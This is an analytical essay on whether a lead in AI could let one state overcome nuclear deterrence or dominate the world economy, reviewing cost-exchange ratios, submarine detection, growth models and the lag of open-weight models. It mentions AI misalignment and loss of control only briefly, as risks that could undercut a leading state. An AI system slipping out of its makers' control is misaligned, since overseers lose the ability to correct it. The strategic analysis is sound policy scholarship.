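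In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed recent case that a large lead in AI could let one state overcome another's nuclear deterrent. He thinks retaliatory forces have survived because destroying them would cost too much, not because it is physically impossible. He argues that a leading state could use large numbers of radar satellites to look for mobile missile launchers and the wakes of submarines, follow the submarines with underwater drones, and keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived.

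Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to counter an extra weapon with what the other side spends on that weapon. If a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always stay ahead. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, but only for the state with the better AI, and the ratio might then reverse.

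A tenfold saving would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile, so neither side would have an advantage. Pimpale's example of a reversal has interceptors costing $100,000, which would take a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving looks doubtful on his own evidence. He cites two American launch companies that spend between about half and 70 percent of their money on research, development and overheads. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two at one company and about three at the other. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale's partial answer is that a device satellites use to orient themselves can sell for over $100,000 and contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, because the price mostly covers design and testing. This shows that some components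 could become much cheaper, but it doesn't show that whole missile shields could.

### Why retaliation is hard to rule out

Missile submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them in an enormous, noisy ocean. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. Each missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so if an attacker missed even one, the retaliation would probably be too destructive for the attack to count as a victory.

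Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors and analysis could locate even the quietest of today's submarines. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reviews the technologies usually mentioned and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that only one of them, using AI to process the sounds that passive sonar picks up, would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. This counts heavily against Pimpale's satellites, which he himself says can reveal submarines only temporarily and, with radar, only in certain conditions. But any forecast made in decades depends on the pace of research. If research became ten times faster, three decades of progress would take three years. Faster research wouldn't make seawater transparent to radar, but it might lead to a method of detection that nobody has yet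 considered.

To be confident of destroying all of a state's missile submarines, an attacker needs a very high chance of destroying each one. Suppose a state has four at sea, and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of destroying each. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is about 66 percent (0.9⁴), which leaves about a 34 percent chance that at least one survives. To reduce this to 1 percent, the enemy would need about a 99.75 percent chance of destroying each submarine.

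The outcomes might not be independent, because a single trick, such as a decoy that fools every sensor, could save all four submarines. In each row of the table, the chance of destroying any one submarine is still 90 percent, and on average 0.4 submarines survive.

| How the attacker's failures are related | Chance that at least one submarine survives | Chance that all four survive |
|---|---|---|
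| They are independent | 34% | 0.01% |
| A shared flaw saves all four 5% of the time; otherwise they are independent | 23% | 5% |
| The attack destroys all four or none | 10% | 10% |
| The attack never misses more than one | 40% | 0% |

Correlated failures make complete success more likely, which helps an attacker who can't tolerate losing even one city. They also make failure much worse, since the whole fleet may then be free to retaliate. A shared flaw also limits what extra weapons can do. If there is a 5 percent chance that the sensors are tracking decoys, sending twice as many torpedoes won't reduce that chance.

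An attacker also has to know these probabilities in advance, and it can't learn them by practising. The OpenAI paper concludes from recent history that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, can solve any problem for which success can be measured, given enough computing power and data. A navy can measure how well its sensors find its own submarines, but until it attacks, it can't measure how well they would find an enemy's whole fleet with all the enemy's decoys in use. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and asks whether he would believe it. The RAND researcher Edward Geist makes the stronger claim that combining the necessary data may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

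Cyberattacks on command systems are harder to assess, because outsiders don't know how secure these networks are and AI is already good at finding software flaws. Pimpale still thinks it unlikely that an attacker could take over early-warning systems outright, and expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying them. Governments have also prepared for losing contact with their forces. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he decides that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may instruct him to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch retaliation if the leadership was dead.

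Missile defence has been disappointing despite vast spending. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system costing about $3.5 trillion over twenty years that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, and a state that lost confidence in its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons some other way. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

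Supporters of the argument can always reply that superintelligence would invent something nobody has thought of. Fearon objects that if AI can do anything the laws of physics permit, policy can't be discussed sensibly, because every defence fails against an imaginary weapon and no government could be trusted with such power anyway. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems. His objection is fair, although a strategist who ruled out unforeseen weapons in 1910 would have been badly wrong by 1945. An unforeseen invention could also make weapons easier to hide.

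Some strategists think an attacker can gain an advantage without destroying all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. Under this view, known as damage limitation, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and a state that can reduce its losses can make more credible threats. The American government has long planned on this basis. Most academic specialists think reducing losses makes little difference, because the few weapons that got through would still do intolerable harm. If the government's view is right, AI could give a state considerable bargaining power without a splendid first strike, though a state that still expected to lose two cities would be some way from world domination.

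### Whether rivals have time to respond

Most of these defences depend on a threatened state having time to use them. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress gives the leader a military advantage with how fast its rivals adapt. If the advantage grows faster than rivals adapt, a first strike may look possible for a time. A partial precedent is the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Navy was surprisingly good at this from the 1960s to the 1980s, but never good enough to consider a splendid first strike.

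Rivals would almost certainly notice millions of new sensors in the oceans or a huge increase in satellite launches, but they might not notice that an AI had started finding their missile launchers in images the leading state was already collecting. This kind of breakthrough would be the most dangerous, because it could leave rivals vulnerable before they responded. States can respond quickly, without advanced AI, by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers or moving the real ones more often.

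Pimpale thinks a state that saw a rival pulling ahead could expand its arsenal, try to close the gap in AI (by sabotage if necessary), or negotiate limits. He expects expanding the arsenal to become unaffordable if the cost-exchange ratio reverses, and he expects the leader to have very little interest in negotiating limits.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a lead could be decisive even if progress is gradual and shared among many countries, a common objection to the idea. By "soft takeoff" Kokotajlo meant a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and in his view Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If a lead of thirty years was decisive then, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough when progress is 10 to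 100 times faster, and companies often have leads of that size. The leader could also build on everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret, so Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, having noticed that leads in time shrink as progress speeds up. Suppose a leader is 300 useful ideas ahead of a rival that discovers 100 a year, which gives it a three-year lead. If both start working ten times faster, the rival can find those 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas. It could get there if it made all its own discoveries and kept them secret. If most of its progress came from published work that helped everybody, its lead in time would shrink dramatically.

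A decisive lead is still possible under the corrected argument. Kokotajlo thinks one would probably emerge if a single company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. A government could increase its share by concentrating talent and chips in one secret programme, provided it kept spies out. The historical examples support the argument less strongly, because they come from a time when a country that fell thirty years behind could do nothing to protect itself. Today, North Korea's weapons are decades behind America's but still deter an invasion.

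### From capability to power

Even a state whose rivals had no time to respond would have to turn its AI into influence over them. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
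- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the other changes

Misalignment and loss of control could easily weaken the leading state, so reaching AGI first might do it more harm than coming second. CNAS argues that possessing AGI would not automatically bring dominance. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could perform at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail. For example, an army would have little use for a new drone that costs ten times as much as the old one but is only three times as effective. The report's recommendations also suggest that a lead might not last, since they include preparing Washington to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

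The leading state might also decide not to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this to ethical and political constraints, including a belief that the public wouldn't accept an unprovoked attack. This is only weak evidence that a leading state would hold back, because America had few bombs in those years and couldn't have counted on an easy victory. Pimpale argues that moral objections may weaken, because more accurate missiles could destroy hardened silos with much smaller warheads. He thinks a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people, rather than the tens of millions a Cold War attack would have killed. The leading state might also not need to carry out such a strike if it could credibly threaten one.

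Military superiority has often failed to produce the political results a state wanted. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years after the Gulf War. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* expects wonder weapons to leave several of the usual obstacles to turning military power into political results in place, and perhaps make some of them worse. A decisive advantage might be different, since none of those enemies faced a state that could destroy its opponents with little harm to itself. But governing a conquered population takes more than the ability to destroy it. Aschenbrenner argues that robotic police and near-perfect surveillance could do the governing, which would require further inventions.

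Governments may act on these fears long before anyone knows whether they are justified. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. A leader who thought a rival was about to gain a disarming first strike might attack before that happened. A more cautious leader could scatter the country's missile launchers, drive them faster and let junior officers decide when to fire. Those precautions would help preserve the deterrent but would also make it easier to start a nuclear war by accident.

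## Whether it would give one state economic dominance

A state might also dominate the others without attacking anyone, by growing so much faster that their economies become insignificant by comparison. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson treats this as another route to a decisive strategic advantage, and one that breaks no international norms. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that rivals would use force to stop the leader. A nuclear-armed rival would also keep its deterrent unless the leader could use its wealth to overcome it.

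### How a lead could widen by itself

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every thirty years. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same steady rate, the American economy will still be eight times as large in a century, so being ahead doesn't help a country pull further ahead.

Davidson thinks AGI and capable robots could change this, because a country could then turn its output directly into more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, as it does in the models that reach infinity, and a big economy would therefore grow faster than a small one. He uses the equation

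Y(t) = Y(0) / (1 − kY(0)t)

where Y(0) is a country's starting output and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The starting growth rate is kY(0), so it is proportional to size.

Suppose a leader has 60 percent of world output and everyone else, acting as a single economy, has 40 percent. The two sides don't trade with or copy each other. If the leader starts out growing at 3 percent a year, the others start at 2 percent.

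| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's share passes 99 percent two months after the last row. If both sides had grown at a steady 3 percent, its share would have stayed at 60 percent.

Nearly all the divergence comes at the end. The leader's output is doubling every twenty months in year 30, and every month by the time its share reaches 99 percent. The argument therefore depends on growth becoming extraordinarily fast before anything stops it. If the acceleration ended after a tenfold expansion, the leader would have 86 percent of world output and the others would have a chance to catch up. Davidson thinks cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could both eventually double in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't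 expect AGI to speed up growth much.

### What could hold the leader back

The simplest obstacle to one state's economic dominance is trade among the others. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to pull ahead alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull ahead of the rest. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. He estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

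But no country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking equipment before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a sudden break might cut output to a third in every country, which would leave the leader's share unchanged, and that an economy doubling every year would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually. This argument is weaker if the break hurts the leader more than its rivals, as it might if the leader depended on a single foreign supplier for its chips.

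He finds the spread of technology much harder to dismiss. Other countries can copy the leader's discoveries instead of making their own, which is partly how Japan and China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Just by announcing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, OpenAI made similar systems much easier for others to build. Companies can guard software to some extent, but anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

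The leader's own companies would also spread the technology by selling it for profit. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American company might earn the most by having its AI tell German workers how to build better robots with German machines. Those robots, and the robots they built in turn, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the profit.

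To outgrow everyone else, a government would have to block many of these sales, even though they would make its own citizens richer. Davidson thinks a bloc of America and its allies is most likely to do this, by extending today's export controls on AI chips so that it outgrows authoritarian countries. A small group that seizes power in a coup might also do it, if it wants dominance for its own sake. He isn't sure whether even a determined government could stop the technology from spreading.

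A bloc might also split. If 51 equal members can leave 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the other 25, and members who foresaw this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government can stop half its own economy from breaking away. The second answer is stronger, but a single country would first have to produce more than half of world output.

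Davidson also considers whether one company could become economically dominant, which matters for any government that assumes it would control what its companies make. Suppose a company with a nine-month lead acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world within its lead, the company would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year just after AGI and thinks the company would probably fail. He later added that the company's AI might be well beyond AGI by then, which makes the scenario more plausible.

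### Claiming resources in space

Nearly all of the Sun's energy misses the Earth, and nobody owns it yet. A country that could collect it would have an enormous new source of growth.

Davidson thinks claiming resources in space could make an existing lead permanent. A lead in technology alone is probably temporary, because once the leader reached the limits of what technology can do, it would slow down and the others would catch up. But if it claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy while it had 90 percent of world output, the others could no longer catch up just by copying its inventions.

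It is less clear that space could create such a lead, and Davidson leaves the question open. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only 60 percent of the resources in space, particularly if other countries realised what was at stake. To get more than 90 percent, it would need some advantage from arriving first, or a believable promise to leave the others alone on Earth.

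### A model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson's argument depends on economic size. Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), models a process in which a lead in AI can grow even if the leader doesn't start with a bigger economy. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time. He does not claim that this advantage would let the leader coerce anyone.

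The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. Every gap is a logarithm, so 0 means the two are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. With simpler letters for the gaps, the equations are:

dT/dt = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

dD/dt = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ₃H

Y = αK + (1 − α)(T + min(D, H))

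T is the gap in the quality of technology, D the gap in how widely the two economies use AI, H the gap in hardware, K the gap in other capital per person, and Y the gap in income per person. The left-hand side of each of the first three lines is the speed at which that gap is changing. The other symbols are:

- φ, ξ and ψ: the leader's temporary head start in technology, use and hardware
- λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃: how each gap changes by itself, with a negative number if the follower tends to catch up
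- β: how much the leader's technology improves because it uses AI more widely
- ρ: how much better technology leads to wider use
- μ: how much extra income goes into extra hardware
- τ: how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use
- α: capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3

In an intelligence explosion, better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it, which the model represents as a positive λ₁.

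The terms with "min" and "max" represent scarce hardware. If the leader's advantage in using AI exceeds its advantage in hardware, the model counts only the part that the hardware can support. This is crude because it compares the two gaps, not the number of chips each side needs. The model can therefore treat hardware as scarce even when the leader has chips to spare.

Sytsma runs the model with both fast and slow investment. If investment is fast, the capital gap soon matches the productivity gap, and Y equals T plus min(D, H). Slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but can't reverse it when hardware is plentiful and the gaps in technology and use are already widening.

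### When the gaps shrink

With plentiful hardware, the result depends on the first two equations. Suppose both gaps tend to close by themselves, so that λ₁ and λ₂ are negative. A technology gap of 1 would sustain a gap in use equal to ρ divided by the rate at which that gap closes. Wider use would in turn sustain a technology gap of βρ/(λ₁λ₂). If this is less than 1, each trip around the loop leaves the lead smaller than before. The lead therefore shrinks when

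λ₁λ₂ > βρ

or, in words, when the product of the two decay rates is greater than the product of the two feedbacks.

Scarce hardware changes the loop. A technology lead now brings extra income, the income buys hardware, and the hardware lets the leader use more AI and learn from it. With fast investment, and again assuming that the follower tends to catch up, the lead shrinks when

λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ

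Reinvestment appears on both sides, because it slows the decay of the hardware gap and also strengthens the feedback. (Both tests also require the follower's tendency to catch up to outweigh any self-reinforcement overall, which is true in all three examples below.)

Sytsma gives numbers for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI progress runs into limits and every lead fades quickly. In the "development flywheel", leads also fade quickly, but using AI improves the technology enormously. The "stable gap" is between these two. In each cell of the table, the lead shrinks only if the first number is larger.

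| Example | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 and 0.005 | 0.06 and 0.0005 | It shrinks either way |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 and 0.08 | 0.015 and 0.01 | It shrinks only if hardware is scarce |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 and 0.81 | 0.02 and 0.09 | It grows either way |

The "stable gap" would double about every five years if hardware were plentiful. Scarce hardware makes it shrink instead, but halving it would take more than thirty years, so it looks like a lasting lead over Sytsma's twenty-year simulation. Raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065, with the leader putting somewhat more of its extra income into hardware, would be enough to make the lead grow.

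In the flywheel, scarce hardware slows the divergence but doesn't stop it. The gap would double every year with plentiful hardware and about every four and a half years with scarce hardware. The gap is measured as a logarithm, so each doubling squares the leader's advantage, and a twofold advantage becomes fourfold and then sixteenfold. No real economy could sustain this for long, and Sytsma notes that the gap would eventually settle at a very large but finite size if followers caught up faster when they were further behind.

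His example of an intelligence explosion sets λ₁ at 0.1 and fails both tests. The two numbers are −0.01 and 0.01 when hardware is plentiful, and 0.005 and 0.015 when it is scarce, so the lead grows in both cases.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these numbers. Sytsma took what he could from studies of smartphone adoption, chip factories and how research ages, and used very wide ranges for the rest. For β and ρ, which have no precedent, he used the full range from 0 to 1. He ran the model 4,000 times with random values from these ranges, using head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Each run covered twenty simulated years.

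He used a hundredfold gap in income as his mark of extreme dominance. If two states started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open that gap in twenty years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire annual income.

The lead faded in 20 to 24 percent of runs, almost regardless of the length of the head start. But a longer head start made a very large income gap more common. With fast investment, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46 percent of runs after a three-month head start and in 62 percent after a two-year one. With slow investment, the figures were 39 and 58 percent.

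Some of this increase comes directly from the head start. With average values from Sytsma's ranges, a two-year head start would make the leader about seven times richer before any feedback began.

In the remaining runs, the lead was still growing but had not reached a hundredfold. Sytsma also counts these as decisive economic advantages, although the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after twenty years. The difference between a 30 percent lead and a hundredfold one matters to a government deciding how much to fear a rival's lead.

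Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone was the cause in the remaining two. A shorter essay with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

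These percentages mainly reflect the ranges that Sytsma chose and should not be read as odds. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had a positive value. In this model, a positive λ₁ always makes the lead grow. He picked the range to cover the possibilities, and there is no evidence that an intelligence explosion has a five-in-eight chance of happening.

By rough arithmetic, about 78 percent of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of the rest. Someone who accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges but gave an explosion a one-in-ten chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent, or about 42 percent if they gave an explosion even odds. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI research will become self-reinforcing in one country and not in the other.

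### How much a follower could still do

Sytsma then took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. One response, which he calls full-stack denial, slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of chips and infrastructure. The other, ecosystem containment, uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each response prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

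| Response | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with an explosion | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Containment, with an explosion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Denial, without an explosion | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, without an explosion | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Even when strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one.

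Acting earlier helped most when there was an explosion. In that case, strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time if it began early, compared with 11.5 percent if it began at the fivefold gap. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, but the weaker versions became somewhat less effective as the follower waited.

The percentages don't clearly support Sytsma's conclusion that timing matters more than strength, or the shorter essay's stronger claim that weak early action beats strong late action. Starting early roughly doubled the success of strong denial against an explosion, but at the fivefold gap, moving from weak to strong denial nearly quadrupled success. A safer conclusion is that a follower loses leverage by waiting, and loses it fastest when the leader's research is self-accelerating.

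"Prevented" also means only that the gap had not reached a hundredfold by year 20. The strong version of denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, while the sample includes λ₁ values up to 0.5, so in most explosions the lead would still be growing and would reach a hundredfold later. The better results rest on only about eighty runs.

They are also hard to reconcile with Sytsma's definition. If strong denial is feasible and works 93 percent of the time, most of those leads were not yet decisive. But it may well not be feasible. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would have to cut the leader off from chips, which it could do only if it or its allies controlled something the leader can't replace. At present, the country restricting chips is the United States, which is also the likelier leader.

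### What the model takes for granted

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, the opposite of Jones and Tonetti's "weak links" assumption. In an appendix he allows AI and people to be imperfect substitutes and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible.

The appendix is less reassuring if AI and people are very poor substitutes. Suppose the follower has equal amounts of AI and human labour, and the leader has a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, the leader has about fifty times as much effective labour per person as the follower. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, it has less than twice as much, because it has too little human labour to go with the AI. Extra AI would be adding little well before the gap reached a hundredfold. Better technology could still make the leader much richer, since in the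 model it raises the productivity of every kind of labour.

The model also assumes that AI does what its operators want. Sytsma leaves out misuse, alignment failures and loss of control, so he can't show whether a leader that expanded quickly would be more likely to lose control of its systems. He also leaves out allies, third countries and trade in goods. Davidson's German factories, which might be the main way technology spreads, appear only as part of the decay rates.

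### How fast capabilities spread now

The speed of catching up is one of the few inputs for which there is some current evidence. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, because its trained parameters are published. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between them and the best closed models is a rough measure of how far China is behind, and of how long everyone else has to wait for comparable models.

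Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the best open-weight model available on each day from January to May 2026 with earlier leading models. On average, the open model was about as good as the leading models had been four months earlier. In late April, for example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's capabilities index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. For the four-month estimate, Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the older model was clearly better. If the open model has to score higher than the older one, the lag is six months.

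The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Companies also don't always release their most capable closed models. On hacking tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since publishing a dangerous model creates an irreversible risk.

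These lags suggest that technology spreads much faster than Sytsma allows. If a follower only copied and stayed six months behind, its catch-up rate in his first equation would be about 2 a year, because a steady lag equals one divided by the rate. The fastest rate he tries is 0.30. At a rate of 2, even the flywheel's lead would shrink once hardware became scarce. But the calculation is rough, and followers also make their own discoveries. If a follower did three-quarters of the work itself, the rate would be only 0.5, which is still faster than anything in Sytsma's sample but too slow to stop the flywheel.

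Having a good model is also different from using it. Sytsma's T covers an economy's technology as a whole, and a country can download a model in an afternoon without knowing how to reorganise its hospitals around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model appeared to match American ones in January 2025, but the shorter essay similarly argues that closing the gap in models does not close the gap in hardware or in use. The essay adds that China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale, so it could gain a decisive advantage without the best models.

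The present lag depends partly on choices the leader could change. One way for rivals to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Davidson points out that a company lets rivals do this when it sells access to its AI. The company could instead use its best model only for its own research, which would cost it revenue but slow the copying. It would have the strongest reason to do so if it believed an intelligence explosion had begun, so a short lag in 2026 is weak evidence that the lag would stay short.

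### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

The other decisive input is λ₁, for which Sytsma's highest value is about 0.5. Recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling the available compute every six months, or about 1.4 a year in natural logarithms. He supposes that automated research makes this progress four times faster, an increase of 3 × 1.4. He also supposes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of rivals' reach, so λ₁ is 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25.

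METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models at nearly double its earlier pace would give about 0.18 by the same method, well inside the range where a lead helps the leader pull further ahead. But more chips or more staff could explain part of the increase, and the calculation relies on an assumption that rivals can't copy a quarter of the speed-up. If they could copy all of it, it would give the leader no lasting advantage.

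Another problem is that the method produces a constant difference in growth rates, but the model uses that number as the strength of a feedback, in which a lead twice as large grows twice as fast. With a constant difference of 0.5 a year, two states that started level would be a hundredfold apart in technology after about nine years, and the gap would stop growing if the follower automated its own research. With a feedback of 0.5, a state that started 65 percent ahead would reach a hundredfold lead in about four and a half years. Evidence that AI makes research faster doesn't show that the speed-up grows with the size of the lead.

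OpenAI reports that its agents succeed at only about a third of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which suggests that full automation is some way off. The open-weight lag is another, indirect test. If American companies alone had a strong loop, Chinese models should be falling behind at an increasing rate. Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points on its index for January 2023 to October 2025, and a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (margin of error 7 to 11) for early 2026. This small increase could be an early effect of a loop, or there may have been no real change.

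Governments watching for one state to gain economic dominance would do better to track how far ahead the leader is in AI capability than how many months ahead it is. Kokotajlo noticed that the same gap in capability takes less time to close when research speeds up everywhere.

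## The fear that only rivals will benefit

Falling behind doesn't always harm a country. Britain kept getting richer after the United States overtook it in the late nineteenth century. People who warn that only China, or only America, will benefit from superintelligence usually have one of four harms in mind, and each depends on different assumptions.

- A rival gains power over the country. The rival would need a lead that it could turn into force or threats, and the country would have to be unable to deter it.
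- Someone refuses the country access. The supplier would need control over who uses its systems and a willingness to lose sales, and no competitor could be offering anything nearly as good.
- The profits go abroad while the harms arrive at home. Either foreign suppliers would keep most of the value their AI creates, or AI would do damage even in countries that got little use from it.
- The country's own spending helps a rival. Stealing or copying the technology would have to be much cheaper than inventing it, and the rival would need enough chips to use what it took.

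The fear of exclusion and the fear of theft are in tension, because a model's owner can't exclude rivals for long if they can copy it within months. But both fears can be justified for different countries, since a rival may steal a model that a law-abiding ally has to wait for permission to buy. All four also assume that whoever builds superintelligence can control it, and a system outside anyone's control might benefit no country.

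### When a richer rival is dangerous

A state's absolute gain from a deal is what it gets in itself, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with its rivals. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states care about both, because no world government protects them and today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

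where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much the gap worries it. Suppose states A and B each have an income of 100, and a deal to share AI would raise A's to 150 and B's to 300. A gains 50 and B gains 200, so the deal is worth 50 − 150k to A, which should refuse if k is above one-third. Grieco expected k to be high between old adversaries and lower between allies, though never zero.

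Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) gives a reason, missing from the formula, why the gap should worry anyone. The states in his model care only about what they themselves end up with, but a partner can use its gains to attack them if fighting would do the partner little enough harm.

Suppose the winner of a war between A and B takes both incomes, minus whatever the fighting destroys, and a state with twice the income wins four times out of five. Before the deal the two are evenly matched, so each could expect less than its current 100 from a war, and neither attacks. After the deal, if fighting would destroy a tenth of the total, B can expect 0.8 × 450 × 0.9 = 324 from a war, more than the 300 it already has. A can expect 81, less than the 100 it started with. A should therefore turn down the deal, even though it would make A 50 percent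 richer. B might not even need to fight, because A would be better off giving up as much as 69 than going to war.

If war would destroy half the total, B could expect only 180 from attacking, so it would keep the peace, and A could safely take the deal. With these numbers, the deal is safe for A as long as war would destroy more than one-sixth of the total. A promise from B not to attack wouldn't help much, because nobody could enforce it once B was stronger.

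Nuclear weapons make a war between great powers far more destructive than that. A rival's extra wealth is therefore dangerous mainly if superintelligence once again lets a state use force without risking such destruction, either by overcoming second-strike capability or by providing a means of coercion that nuclear weapons can't deter.

Relative gains also matter less when there are many states, as Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). In the extreme case, a state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all the others. If it has one rival, a deal that gives each of them 1 is worthless to it. In a world of eleven similar states, the same deal raises the average of the other ten by only 0.1, so the state comes out 0.9 ahead. It should even accept a deal that gives its partner five times as much as it gets. If it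 refuses, the partner may sign with another state.

This is encouraging for a country like Brazil, which deals with many states and doesn't expect any of them to invade. It is less encouraging for the United States and China, which compare themselves mainly with each other, or for a small country with one threatening neighbour. If one state could overpower all the others combined, the number of states would make no difference.

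### Who keeps the profits

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus calculated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers, mostly through lower prices. This is some evidence against the fear that foreigners will keep the profits.

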